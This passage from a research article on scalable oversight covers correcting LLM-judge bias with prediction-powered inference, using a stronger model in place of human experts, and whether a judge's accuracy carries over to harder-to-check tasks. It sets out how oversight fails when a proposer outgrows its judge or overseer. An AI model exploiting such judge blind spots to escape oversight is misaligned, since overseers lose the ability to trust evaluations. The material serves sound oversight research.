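A later version of the method fixes this by taking a weighted average of the combined estimate and the experts' own, giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. But in this example it makes 200 labels only as informative as about 240. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in general, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than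 half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models graded much weaker ones.

The same method can estimate the co-trained judge's own accuracy. Y is then 1 if that judge's verdict is correct, and f is 1 if a reference judge agrees with it.

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but it does depend on how researchers collect and use the labels:

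- The judge must not have trained on the experts' labels. A co-trained judge that had learned from those 200 answers would probably make fewer mistakes on them than on the others, so the correction would be wrong.
- The experts must check a random sample. If they check only the answers that look suspicious, the correction won't apply to the rest.
- Researchers must choose the sample size in advance. As *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes, the usual margin of error isn't valid if they keep adding labels until they like the result.

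Each judge checkpoint also needs its own correction, because training can change its bias. If every judge marks the same saved answers, one set of expert labels is enough for all of them. A new proposer checkpoint writes new answers, so the experts have to label those as well.

Removing the judge's bias without any expert labels would be cheaper, but the bias can't be identified from the judge's verdicts alone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this for judges that compare two answers. If a judge tends to prefer longer answers, it may be biased towards length, or the longer answers may be better, and the comparisons alone can't distinguish the two. Tests on fifteen judges found a strong bias towards length in cheap models and none in the most capable ones, so a correction measured on one judge may not suit another.

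### A stronger model in place of the experts

For tasks that no program can check, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a smaller proposer and judge, and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for ground truth. This resembles sandwiching with a model as the expert. Using a model is much cheaper than hiring people, so researchers could apply this method to every checkpoint.

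The stronger model must be more accurate than the trained models, and it must not share the judge's blind spots. If the proposer becomes better than the stronger model, the scores can even move in the wrong direction. Dorner and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, when a judge grades by comparing answers with its own. Suppose that the judge is right on 84 of 100 questions, and that the proposer is right on all of those and some others:

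| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier proposer | 90 | 94 |
| Later proposer | 95 | 89 |

The earlier proposer matches the judge on the 84 questions that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong. The later proposer has corrected five of those shared mistakes, so it loses a point for each.

High overall agreement with experts isn't enough to rule this out. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with the truth on a share r of each model's answers is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, that is ten percentage points, more than many training runs gain. In practice, the judge's errors on two checkpoints of the same proposer may largely cancel out, but researchers would need expert labels for both checkpoints to know.

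The suggestion therefore suits experiments that use models well below the current best to test whether an oversight method works. It doesn't work for the most capable model available, because there is no stronger one to consult.

### Does accuracy carry over?

The main objection to all these tests is that a judge's accuracy on answers researchers can check may be a poor guide to its accuracy on answers they can't. When researchers know the answers to a task, it is usually because something makes errors visible, such as a passage to quote or a program to run. A judge may learn to rely on those aids. Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate on programming and logic puzzles, describe its benefit on tasks that are harder to check as a hypothesis.

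Some indirect evidence supports the objection. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained language models with different kinds of reward and tested how far the gains transferred. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. But rewards from an automatic check produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts the models trained on. The study trained the models being judged rather than the judges, and judging may transfer differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that skills learned from checkable answers will carry over to open-ended work.

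The best reply is to measure how quickly accuracy declines as tasks become harder to check. Researchers can arrange tasks with known answers in steps, train the judge on the easiest, and use the answers to the others only for measurement. To make a single task harder to check, they can give the judge less time, hide parts of the source text, or remove the automatic check on quotations. They can also keep the task the same and use more capable debaters. These invented results show two possible outcomes:

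| Step | Original judge | Trained judge, run A | Trained judge, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (used for training) | 72% | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 68% | 79% | 81% |
| 3 | 64% | 71% | 76% |
| 4 | 60% | 62% | 71% |

Accuracy falls in both runs, as expected when tasks get harder. The important measure is the lead over the original judge. In run A it shrinks from 14 points to 2, so there is little reason to expect any benefit on a fifth step. In run B it falls only to 11, so some benefit on the next step is plausible.

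Studies of fixed judges suggest that the decline can be steep. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which a model checking solutions without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. Elasky and colleagues cite Engels and others (2025), who measured how often oversight succeeded in four games as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew.

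A graded test still requires extrapolation from the last step with known answers to the first without them. The judge might lose its advantage suddenly at that point, for example because every earlier step included some fact it could verify. Researchers can test their extrapolation by fitting the trend to the first three steps and writing down a prediction for the fourth before looking at its answers. If the prediction is far off, they have little basis for predicting the fifth.
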